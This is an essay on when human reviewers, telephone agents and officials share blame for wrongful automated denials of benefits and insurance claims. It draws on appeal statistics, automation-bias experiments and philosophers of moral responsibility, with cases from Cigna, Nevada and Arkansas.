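The reviewer in office A makes no mistakes, the one in office B misses nine errors in ten, and the one in office C does more harm than good. The override rate is *wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*, where *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer changes, and *f* is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer changes by mistake. Nobody can work out all three values from the override rate alone. To tell the offices apart, somebody has to recheck a random sample of the refusals that the reviewer approved, as well as the ones that the reviewer changed.

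Even that would be difficult in Poland. A reviewer can check a doctor's report to see whether the software misread 20 as 200, but there was no document against which to check a person's "employment potential".

The time reviewers spend on each case is often better evidence of how carefully they review than their override rate is. Careful reviewers may rarely override accurate software, but 1.2 seconds is too short to review a claim carefully, however accurate the software is.

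### What appeals can show

Appeals at least bring in someone who looks at the case again. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired a US House committee looking into PxDx, noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that Medicare pays for) appealed about one in five denials of treatment requests. ProPublica reported that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

Patients appealed 20 of every 100 denials and won 16 of those appeals. This 80 per cent success rate does not show that 80 per cent of all denials were wrong, because nobody looked again at the 80 that were not appealed. If all of those were correct, 16 per cent of the denials were wrong, and if none were, 96 per cent were. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but it cannot be worked out from the appeals.

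Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, wholly or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore reversed just under 10 per cent of all denials, wholly or partly.

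The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Doctors probably pick the cases they expect to win, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent a document that was missing the first time. An insurer can also uphold a bad denial, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's blood test.

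Rodgers suggested that if the Medicare figures were at all illustrative, PxDx was leaving patients with bills that Cigna should have paid. Her caution was justified, because the figures concerned requests made before treatment in a public programme, whereas PxDx handled claims for cheap tests that had already been done. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. This doesn't show that the other 95 per cent would accept the denial as correct, because many people will pay a bill for a few hundred dollars rather than spend months disputing it. Former employees said that Cigna knew this.

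### Experiments

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by choosing the computer's suggestions themselves, or by using old cases whose outcomes they know, but the task is artificial. Participants have no backlog or manager, and no real claimant loses anything when they make a mistake. Participants also know that researchers are studying them, which may make them more careful than they would be on the ninetieth case of the day.

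In an early experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen had 554 online workers estimate how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score did alone. They also judged the algorithm's accuracy poorly. Seeing the score led them to raise their estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

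Their later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), is closer to the denial of a service. In it, 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. The risk score made people's predictions about the loans more accurate, but it also made them more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. Both experiments showed laypeople only a score, so they are weak evidence of how trained staff respond to newer software that drafts a page of reasons.

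In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three Dutch experiments, whose participants included civil servants, on two possible failings. One was automation bias, which they measured by testing whether people followed an algorithm's advice, despite warning signs, more than the same advice from a human expert. The other was selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

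Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three experiments, which had samples of 605, 904 and 1,345, the last made up of civil servants. This is good evidence against the idea that people defer to a computer because it is a computer. It doesn't show that they check its advice properly, since they could be equally careless with a human expert's. Selective adherence did appear in the second experiment, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them wary, in which case the effect may wear off.

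For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the first as the second, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. The decisions were simulated, but lenders and employers would choose people like these as reviewers, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from online workers.

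An American hiring experiment had similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with help from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured one race. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI or with an unbiased system, but with a biased one they chose the candidates it favoured in up to 90 per cent of cases. Discrimination may be especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because each recommendation can look reasonable and the pattern shows up only across many of them. The misread walking distance is much easier to catch, at least for a reviewer who opens the report.

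The amount of work it takes to disagree also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Labelling data is very different from deciding whether someone gets help finding work, but the finding fits the Polish job centres, where counsellors had to write an explanation only if they changed the computer's answer.

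## When approving a denial makes the reviewer responsible

Reviewers often approve a computer's mistakes, but whether they deserve blame for it is a separate matter. In the disability office, the reviewer approved a refusal because the screen showed 200 metres where the doctor had written 20. The argument for blaming the reviewer has four premises:

1. A person is blameworthy for a wrong that he or she contributes to with enough control and knowledge.
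2. By approving the refusal, the reviewer contributed to it.
3. The reviewer could have withheld approval.
4. The reviewer knew, or should have known, that the refusal was wrong.

The first premise says that control and knowledge are together enough for blame, which is slightly stronger than saying that blame requires them. Philosophers usually accept both claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). *Don't blame me* (2026) applies similar conditions to people who oversee AI systems. The premise may need an exception for duress. If a manager threatens to sack a reviewer unless they approve a refusal they know is wrong, the reviewer has some excuse, whether or not the threat counts as a loss of control.

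Another school of thought began with the British philosopher Peter Strawson in 1962. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, its members think that reactions such as resentment make someone responsible, rather than merely being evidence that they are. Its defenders usually require the resentment to be fitting, since young children wouldn't become responsible if most people started blaming them. Without that requirement, a reviewer would become responsible as soon as enough claimants were angry. To judge whether resentment of a reviewer is fitting, one still has to ask what the reviewer could do and what they knew.

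The second premise is true in this office because no refusal goes out without an approval. Approving a refusal doesn't make the reviewer its main author, and contributing to someone else's wrong (complicity) usually deserves less blame than committing it. The approval doesn't reduce the office's responsibility either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled three hundred proposals a day, and argues that under European and Indian data-protection law the organisation remains as accountable after the approval as before. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent's proposals.

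### Could the reviewer have done otherwise?

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, distinguishes two kinds of control with the example of a driver turning right. The driver has guidance control because they steer the car to the right, and regulative control because they could have steered it to the left. The third premise requires regulative control, but Fischer thinks guidance control is enough. He gives the example of Matthew, who sees a child struggling in the sea and rescues the child without hesitation. If Matthew had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him rescue the child anyway. He could not have done otherwise, but he still deserves praise, because the guilt played no part in what he did.

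Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea into a theory, which *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains and then criticises. A person has guidance control over an act if it comes from a way of deciding that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. It is moderately responsive if the person would recognise good reasons to act differently in a range of situations that form an understandable pattern, and would act on such a reason in at least one of them. Someone who buys a concert ticket for 50 dollars fails this test if they would see that 5 million dollars was too much but not that 6 million was, because that pattern is not understandable.

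The disability reviewer passes the test, because they would have stopped the refusal if the screen had shown 20, 30 or 40 metres. It's less clear that a doctor who signs fifty denials with one click passes, because nothing in any of the files could have affected the click. But the doctor could have responded to reasons when deciding whether to sign in batches, so it makes more sense to blame the doctor for that earlier decision.

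Now suppose a supervisor worried about the budget had privately decided to reverse any override that day. The reviewer didn't know this and approved the misread refusal without opening the doctor's report. Philosophers call an example like this, in which someone or something is ready to force a result but never has to, a Frankfurt case, after Harry Frankfurt.

The approval was still the reviewer's own act, because the supervisor did nothing and the reviewer would have clicked the same way if the supervisor had been away. The reviewer could have withheld approval, though the claimant would still not have got her money. In a stricter version of the case, a software fault would record an approval whichever button the reviewer pressed. The approval would still be the reviewer's own act if the reviewer meant to approve and pressed "approve".

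It's harder to say whether the reviewer is also responsible for failing to stop the refusal. In another of Fischer's examples, John can't be bothered to save a drowning child, and doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. John is responsible for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for not saving the child.

Fischer compares this with the philosopher Alison McIntyre's example of two forest rangers who each decide not to light a backfire that would stop a forest fire from spreading. The first doesn't know that his fuel has leaked away and his matches are wet. The second has what he needs, but a neurologist is monitoring his brain and would have changed his mind if he had seriously considered lighting the backfire. Neither ranger could have stopped the fire, but the second would have stopped it if he had decided to and tried, and only he seems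 responsible for letting it spread.

The reviewer is like the ranger with wet matches, because trying to override the refusal would have achieved nothing. The reviewer may therefore be to blame for approving without checking and for not trying to stop the refusal, but not for failing to stop it. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman thinks the consequences of a decision add nothing to the blame a person deserves for making it. If he is right, the reviewer is equally blameworthy with or without the supervisor. That seems right about blame, but the supervisor would still matter to anyone deciding who should compensate the claimant.

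The third premise is therefore slightly too strong. For the reviewer to be responsible, the approval must be their own act and must come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons, but they need not have been able to change the outcome.

Todd and Tognazzini object that even this may not be enough for blame. They imagine Tony, who sees that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but cannot see this about one particular person. Tony responds to reasons well in general, so he has guidance control when he slaps that person, but it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. They suggest that, to be blameworthy, a person must at least be able to recognise the actual reason against what they are doing. Tony knows the facts but can't see why they matter, whereas the reviewer is missing a fact. The requirement is still reasonable for the reviewer, who could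 have discovered that the doctor wrote 20 only if there was some way to see the report.

### Should the reviewer have known?

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four things a person may have to be aware of to deserve blame: what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. The reviewer knew that they were approving a refusal, that they could change the result, and that the claimant would otherwise go without money, but they did not know that the claimant met the walking test.

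Ignorance of this kind usually excuses a person, unless they are to blame for being ignorant. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do next is wrong. The reviewer's benighting act was failing to open the report, and the wrongful approval followed seconds later. Most philosophers think that if the reviewer is to blame for failing to open the report, ignorance does not fully excuse the approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Smith as one of the few who question this. If the reviewer is to blame only for the benighting act, then someone who skips a report and approves a wrong denial is no more blameworthy than someone who skips a report and happens to approve a correct one.

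Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, argued in 2004 that people are to blame for their ignorance much less often than we think. To blame the reviewer for not opening the report, we must show that they knew they ought to open it. If they didn't know, we must find an earlier point at which they culpably failed to learn this, and the same question arises about that failure. Rosen thinks the search can end only at a case of akrasia, or weakness of will, in which someone did what they believed at that moment to be wrong, all things considered. If nobody in the office opens the reports and the reviewer has never thought about it, the reviewer is probably blameless on Rosen's view.

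This would give reviewers an odd incentive, because they could best avoid blame by never thinking about whether they were doing the job properly. Some of Rosen's critics reply that a belief can count even when the person isn't consciously thinking about it. Others, including Alexander Guerrero, argue that a person who is merely unsure whether an act is wrong may have a duty not to do it. This second reply fits reviewers well. An office appoints a reviewer because some of its proposed refusals may be wrong, and a reviewer who understands this knows that approving one unchecked is risky, which stops Rosen's regress quite early. The reply is weaker if the office told the reviewer that the figures had already been checked and that the job was only to compare them with 50.

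A third group of critics thinks that a person can deserve blame without knowing they are doing wrong, if they could and should have known better. In one of their examples, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school distracts her for hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She meant no harm and the situation was unpredictable, but many people still think she is to blame because she was capable of remembering. On this view, even a conscientious reviewer who forgets to open one report may deserve some blame. That seems harsh if it is the ninetieth case of the day, but these philosophers excuse people whose circumstances made it unreasonable to expect them to notice.

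### Blame for taking the job

Reviewers who have no time to check a denial may be to blame for being in that position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that someone who doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility when they act may still be responsible because they met them at a suitable earlier time. Philosophers call this tracing. For example, a drunk driver who has no control at the moment of the crash may be responsible because they had control when they ordered the drinks.

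Suppose someone accepts the reviewer's job knowing that most of the medical reports will be too long to read. They can foresee that somebody will lose a benefit, but not who. Some philosophers think blame requires foreseeing the specific harm, while others think it is enough to foresee harm of a general kind. The second view is more plausible here, because if foresight had to be specific, nobody could be to blame for knowingly joining a process that harms one stranger in a hundred.

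However, foresight alone doesn't make a reviewer blameworthy, because taking the job must also have been wrong, and often it wasn't. A reviewer who can read only a third of the reports may still save more claimants than a less careful replacement would, and may need the salary. Taking the job would be wrong if the office wanted only a signature and the reviewer knew this when applying. Most reviewers probably fall between these cases and learn how little they can check only after they start. Blame then depends less on having accepted the job than on what they do once they know, such as whether they ask for more time or keep approving denials in silence.

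### When is trusting the computer a fault?

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two types of automation bias. In the weak type, a person follows the computer without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as a reviewer would who never opened the report. In the strong type, the person has seen the evidence and follows the computer anyway, as a reviewer would who opened the report, saw 20 and still trusted the software's 200.

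Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak automation bias as negligence, because the person should have known better given their role and the evidence accessible to them. But evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise, without unreasonable difficulty, that it conflicts with the system's output. A link to a report doesn't make the report accessible if the workload leaves no time to read it. The paper therefore doesn't count mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias at all. This restriction is useful because without it, an employer could set an impossible quota and blame the resulting mistakes on its employees' psychology.

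There is some evidence for the strong type, though it may sound too foolish to be common. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathologists used an AI system to help them make 560 estimates of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. In 67 cases they replaced their own earlier assessment with the system's answer, which made the estimate better in 29 and worse in 38. In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, some participants judged that another player was very likely to let them down. Only 6 per cent of them cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

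Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 worsened estimates as automation bias. This makes sense for measuring whether people trust a system too much, but it is a poor way to assign blame. If a pathologist deferred twice for the same reason and was wrong only once, they can hardly have been at fault only that time. Whether deferring was reasonable depends on what the pathologist knew beforehand.

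Their example of a loan officer passes this test better. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk, and the officer defers because it has usually been accurate, despite knowing that its training data contained too few people with irregular incomes. That knowledge gave the officer a specific reason to distrust the system about this applicant before anyone knew how the loan would turn out.

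People also defer to systems they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Someone who does this isn't showing automation bias and can't plead ignorance, though the pressure on them may be a partial excuse.

### Five reviewers

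If a reviewer has half an hour for each case, training on poor scans and authority to change any refusal, but approves a refusal based on a misread report without opening the report, they are blameworthy for not checking and, on most views, for the wrongful refusal too. Smith might limit the blame to the failure to check. For Rosen, blame would depend first on whether the reviewer realised at the time that they ought to open the report. If the reviewer had opened it, looked carefully and honestly misread a smudged 20 as 200, they would have made a mistake but would not deserve blame.

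When a reviewer has authority but less than four minutes per case, whether they are to blame depends on the length of the reports. If it takes one minute to open a report and find the walking distance, the reviewer can do this for all 120 cases in two hours, leaving five and a half hours for everything else. The quota is then a weak excuse. If it takes ten minutes, the reviewer can open at most 45 reports in the day, and at least 75 refusals will go out or wait with their reports unread. Nobody can blame the reviewer for failing to read all 120, but the reviewer may be to blame for reading none. Some reviewers have far less time. Wagner cites an estimate that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

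A reviewer who doesn't have time to read a medical report still controls what they claim to have done. If approving a denial certifies that they considered the medical evidence, a reviewer who approves it without reading the report knowingly makes a false statement. The manager may also know that it is false, but the claimant doesn't. The reviewer is therefore not to blame for leaving the report unread, but is somewhat to blame for certifying that they considered it, unless they had no realistic way to refuse. Rosen's argument does little to excuse the reviewer for this, at least if they believe that false certification is wrong.

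A reviewer who has no power to change a refusal isn't to blame for it. If the screen has only an "approve" button, for example, and the refusal goes out at five o'clock whether or not the reviewer presses it, neither approving nor objecting affects the outcome. The reviewer may still be to blame for lending their name to a sham review if they understood that they were doing so.

A powerless reviewer who wrongly believes they can stop refusals, and carelessly approves them, is more like John on the beach, and is to blame for not trying. Philosophers would disagree more about a reviewer who knows they are powerless and would have approved the refusal anyway. Neil Levy thinks people deserve blame only if they believed they had an alternative. Carolina Sartorio thinks people can deserve blame without that belief, as long as thinking they had no choice played no part in their decision. Sartorio's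 view seems better for a reviewer who was glad to see the claimant refused. Even then, the blame is for the attitude and the willing approval, and it would be strange to blame the reviewer for the claimant's lost income too.

**A system more accurate than the reviewer.** Suppose the software correctly decides whether claimants qualify in 97 per cent of cases, the reviewer, working alone, does so in 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the software will be right and the reviewer wrong in about 97, and the reverse will be true in about 27. So when they disagree, the software is right about 78 per cent of the time. A reviewer who knows these figures and has no special information about the case can reasonably believe the software's decision is correct, even though it contradicts their own judgment.

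That changes when the reviewer knows something about the case that makes the general figure a poor guide to it. If the software is right in only 60 per cent of cases with a poor scan, while the reviewer is still right in 90 per cent, then in 1,000 such cases the software will be right in 60 disagreements and the reviewer in 360. A reviewer who can see that the scan is poor, and knows that the software is less accurate on poor scans, should trust their own reading.

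Even if a reviewer should believe that a refusal is probably correct, approving it may still be wrong. If the first set of figures applies to proposed refusals, a reviewer who thinks the claimant should be paid still has a 22 per cent chance of being right. Paying is then better on average if wrongly refusing a disabled person is more than about 3.6 times as bad as wrongly paying someone (97 divided by 27). Telephoning the doctor may be better than either paying or refusing. A reviewer who defers in ordinary cases is therefore blameless only if the office has asked them to find the most likely answer, or if the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious.

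Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at something they can't check in a reasonable time. But in high-stakes decisions, they think a reviewer who has seen contrary evidence owes a reason drawn from the case itself, and that the system's good record isn't enough. The claimant does deserve such a reason, but a reviewer who followed the more accurate system doesn't necessarily deserve blame for lacking one, particularly if the office bought a system that gives no reasons. The stronger complaint is that a reviewer who always defers adds nothing to the software's accuracy, so the office shouldn't present the review as a human safeguard.

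A denial can be correct under an unjust rule. If Parliament has cut the walking distance to 10 metres and the claimant can walk 20, the reviewer may read the whole file and find no mistake. The reviewer then has all the facts but may not realize the rule is unjust, so the fourth premise concerns moral knowledge. Rosen believes that moral ignorance excuses just as factual ignorance does. Philosophers who tie blame to a lack of concern for others disagree, since a person can show contempt for someone without believing that contempt is wrong.

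FitzPatrick argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that moral ignorance excuses only some people. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick blames Potter if he could reasonably have learned better but didn't because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. Levy objects that Potter sees no reason to question himself, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. But a reviewer who sees the effects of a denial rule every day has more reason than most people to question it.

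Even a reviewer who thinks the rule is unjust usually does no wrong by applying it. If officials paid benefits according to their own views of justice, claimants' results would depend on which official they got, as in the old Dutch grants office. This defence holds only if a legitimate legislature made the rule and the reviewer uses whatever discretion the rule leaves. It weakens as the injustice becomes more serious, and it fails for a rule that, say, cut off benefits to disabled people of one religion to drive them out of the country. Applying a 10-metre test is probably excusable, though someone who thinks that officials should never take part in serious injustice would disagree.

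### What a blameless reviewer still owes

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that people can be answerable for harm even when they did nothing wrong. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to say that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver is answerable because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. When a person's precautions fail, the duty behind them becomes a duty to do the next best thing, which includes explaining oneself to the people affected.

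David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks someone is answerable for an outcome only if it reflects their judgment, and a careful driver who hits a child has neither endorsed the result nor found anything to change in how he drives. This disagreement matters less for reviewers than for drivers, because a reviewer who learns that poor scans turn 20 into 200 nearly always has something to change.

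Suppose the claimant's medical report was forty pages long and the reviewer, through no fault of their own, had no time to read it. The reviewer helped to cause the refusal and had the job of guarding against wrong ones, so on Kiener's view they owe the claimant an answer. A short one, such as "I had under four minutes and did not read your doctor's report", would be honest and would probably help the claimant's appeal. An office that forbids reviewers to say this prevents them from meeting their obligation, and should give the answer itself.

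A reviewer who has no power to change a decision has less to answer for. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss people who set the rules for AI agents in advance. They argue that these people can be answerable without being at fault because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the disability office, the ministry and the managers had that opportunity, but a reviewer with only an "approve" button did not. That reviewer can answer for their own approval but not for the refusal.

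Someone who was blameless when a mistake happened can still have a duty to report and correct it, because that duty depends on what they know now. If the claimant wins her appeal and the reviewer hears why, the reviewer now knows that the software misreads poor scans. They should tell whoever can fix it and reopen any similar refusals they have the authority to change. A reviewer who says nothing and keeps approving refusals based on poor scans can no longer use ignorance as an excuse, and even Rosen would blame them if they knew that keeping quiet was wrong.

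## When passing on a denial makes the messenger responsible

The telephone agent in the disability office first heard of the claimant when she called to ask why the office had refused her, and by then the agent could do nothing about the refusal. Real telephone staff are often in this position. According to Nevada DETR's *Nevada Unemployment Claim* (2026), a guide from the state's employment department, phone staff know no more about a claim under review than the claimant's online account shows, and they cannot speed up the review.

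Other messengers include the caseworker whose name is on a letter that a computer wrote, and the pharmacist who tells a customer that the insurer won't pay. In a comment on a post by the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, a reader who claimed to be a pharmacist said they were usually the first person patients heard the word "denied" from.

A messenger who can't change a refusal can still be responsible for harm, because blame requires control and the messenger controls what they tell the claimant. Suppose an agent wants to end the call and falsely says that a doctor has already checked the claim and that appeals never succeed. If the claimant believes this and gives up, the agent has cost her the money she would have won on appeal.

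Helping to carry out a wrong doesn't always make someone responsible for it. If it did, an interpreter who translates the refusal letter would share the blame, and so would a daughter who reads it to a mother who can't see. The victims of most wrongs would also be better off if nobody helped to carry them out, but once the office has refused a claimant, she is better off if somebody tells her, because she can't appeal against a refusal she hasn't heard about.

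### Taking part and contributing

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intended to do his part in the raid, whether or not he wanted the city destroyed.

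On this account, the agent can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the refusal would have stood no matter who answered the phone. But it matters that the agent intended to help run a benefit office, and that nobody there set out to refuse people who qualified. If managers had told staff to turn away as many people as possible, whatever the rule said, an agent who knowingly helped would be taking part in a wrong.

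The cleaner also helps with "running a benefit office", which is a difficulty for Kutz's account. Kutz can reply that what participants owe depends on their position. The claimant can reasonably expect an explanation and perhaps an apology from the agent, but neither from the cleaner. That reply is sensible, but it leaves his account clearer about who is involved than about how much blame they deserve.

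In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that people are complicit in a wrong only if their contribution was or might have been essential to it and they knew or should have known that they were contributing. Complicity is worse when the wrong is serious, the contribution is central, and the person acts freely and knowingly and shares the wrongdoer's purpose, but people can be complicit without sharing that purpose. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid workers fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, knowing that some of the aid strengthened the killers. Lepora and Goodin think such help can be complicit and still be the right thing to give.

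The agent contributed nothing to the original refusal, which took effect before the claimant rang. They didn't know that the software had misread the report, and they didn't want her to be refused. So far, Lepora and Goodin would find little or no complicity.

But the claimant keeps losing money every month until somebody reverses the refusal. If she tells the agent on the phone that her doctor wrote 20 metres, the agent has reason to suspect an error. An agent who replies that the system doesn't make mistakes helps keep the refusal in place, since the reply may decide whether she appeals. The caseworker named on the letter may play a larger part. If a cut can't take effect until the recipient has been sent a notice, whoever sends it takes a necessary step. If the computer sends the letters and only prints the caseworker's name on them, the caseworker has contributed nothing except a name,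 though they have good reason to object to its use.

### What a job can excuse

An agent who follows the office's script may say that passing on a denial is just part of the job. Arthur Applbaum examines this defence in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) through Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then the revolutionaries, who had him behead the king and later one another. Applbaum has Sanson argue that he was a professional who carried out lawful sentences and left politics to others. Applbaum replies that a professional role can add a description to an act but can't remove the ones that already applied. When Sanson carried out a death sentence he also killed a man, and if the killing was wrong, calling it an execution doesn't make it right.

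The agent's role excuses a good deal. A benefit office couldn't function if each agent decided which refusals to pass on, and telling people about refusals is useful work. "I told her what the office had decided" is an adequate defence if the agent did only that. But if the script says that a specialist examined every claim, and the agent knows that no specialist did, then reading it to the claimant deceives her, and following the script doesn't excuse the deception.

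An agent isn't lying if they reasonably believe the script. But their excuse is ignorance, so it no longer applies once they learn the truth, even if their job stays the same.

### Regret without fault

In *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams introduced agent-regret with the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Anyone can regret the child's death, but only the driver can regret it as something he did, and he will probably want to make amends even though he wasn't to blame.

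Most messengers have no reason for agent-regret about the denial itself, because they didn't cause it. A pharmacist can be sorry for a patient as anyone would be. But suppose the agent honestly tells the claimant that the office's record shows she can walk 200 metres, and that the record is usually right. The claimant assumes she has misunderstood the test and lets the appeal deadline pass. A month later, the agent learns that the software misreads poor scans.

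The agent did nothing wrong, but their words persuaded her to give up. It would be natural for the agent to ring her back and explain how to ask for a late appeal, and rather cold to think only "I wasn't to know". A good manager would allow time for that call and wouldn't treat it as an admission of fault.

### Who considered the case?

A messenger shouldn't let a claimant believe that a person considered her case when nobody did. A messenger can easily give that impression without an outright lie, for example by sending a letter that begins "after careful consideration" and ends with a caseworker's name. The claimant may then decide not to appeal because she thinks an expert has already read her doctor's report. Agents often don't know who looked at a case, but they can say, "I can't see whether anyone read the report."

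The problem is harder when a computer writes the reasons and an official signs them. In Nevada, someone who appeals against an unemployment-benefit decision gets a hearing before a referee, who writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that a Google tool would soon read the hearing record and draft the ruling for the referee to approve. During tests, it had sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both problems had been fixed. The contract required at least nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by staff. If the tool only just met that standard, one in ten of its decisions would be wrong, and referees would have to catch them.

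Referees have the authority to change the draft, so they are more than messengers. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, says they keep "full authority and accountability". But a referee who signs without thinking about the case passes on the software's reasons as their own. The entry also claims the tool has cut decision times by up to 75 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the later report that the department was still testing it on old appeals.

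Officials expect a draft to take five minutes and the referee's review another 10 to 30. An appeal takes from 10 minutes to several hours without the tool, so the simplest appeals could take longer with it. In *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, Okemwa quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who said that the department would get the savings it wanted only if the review was "very cursory". She may be too pessimistic about long cases, where a referee could check a draft carefully and still save time on the writing.

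Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that officials shouldn't delegate the thinking behind a decision. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider objections to a building project but relied on a summary of them. The court held that the minister had to know what the objections were and form his own view. Pasquale also points out that under Nevada's plan, the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. That could reveal faults in the software, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, as the demand for written explanations did in Poland's job centres.

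A referee who listened to the witnesses, reached a conclusion, and found that a language model's draft expressed it accurately can honestly sign the draft, because the reasons are the referee's own. Pasquale rejects the comparison with a clerk's draft, because a clerk reasons about the facts and a language model predicts words. Even if he is right about language models, the signature is still honest. It would be dishonest if the ruling said that the referee disbelieved a witness, and the referee had never thought about whether to believe that witness.

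This matters to the claimant as well as to the referee's conscience. Pasquale quotes experts who warn that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. A finding that no person made could therefore be very hard to overturn. Claimants may not even know to complain. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, notes that it is unclear whether the department will tell them about the tool.

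### Giving the true reason

A messenger can give a false reason for a denial even if every statement about the claimant is true. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri imagine an agency that scores claims by how closely their wording resembles that of earlier successful claims. A chatbot then writes an explanation in the style of past rulings. The explanation might accurately describe the claimant's bad back and the jobs she could still do, even though the agency denied her claim because of its score. A caseworker who knows this and sends her the explanation is misleading her about why she was denied.

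In Arkansas, the staff who met recipients couldn't tell them why their care had been cut. Through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, the state pays for aides to help elderly and disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received. From 2016, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. A state review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of recipients had lost hours. Legal Aid, which represented some of them in court, says senior officials testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the agency who could.

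Kevin De Liban, Legal Aid's lawyer, recalled that the nurses would say, "It's not me; it's the computer." This was true, and better than inventing a medical reason, but it gave people nothing to dispute. The state cut care from 46 hours a week to 35 for Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), the algorithm's inventor found during the trial that the software had put her in the wrong group, an error no nurse could have told her about.

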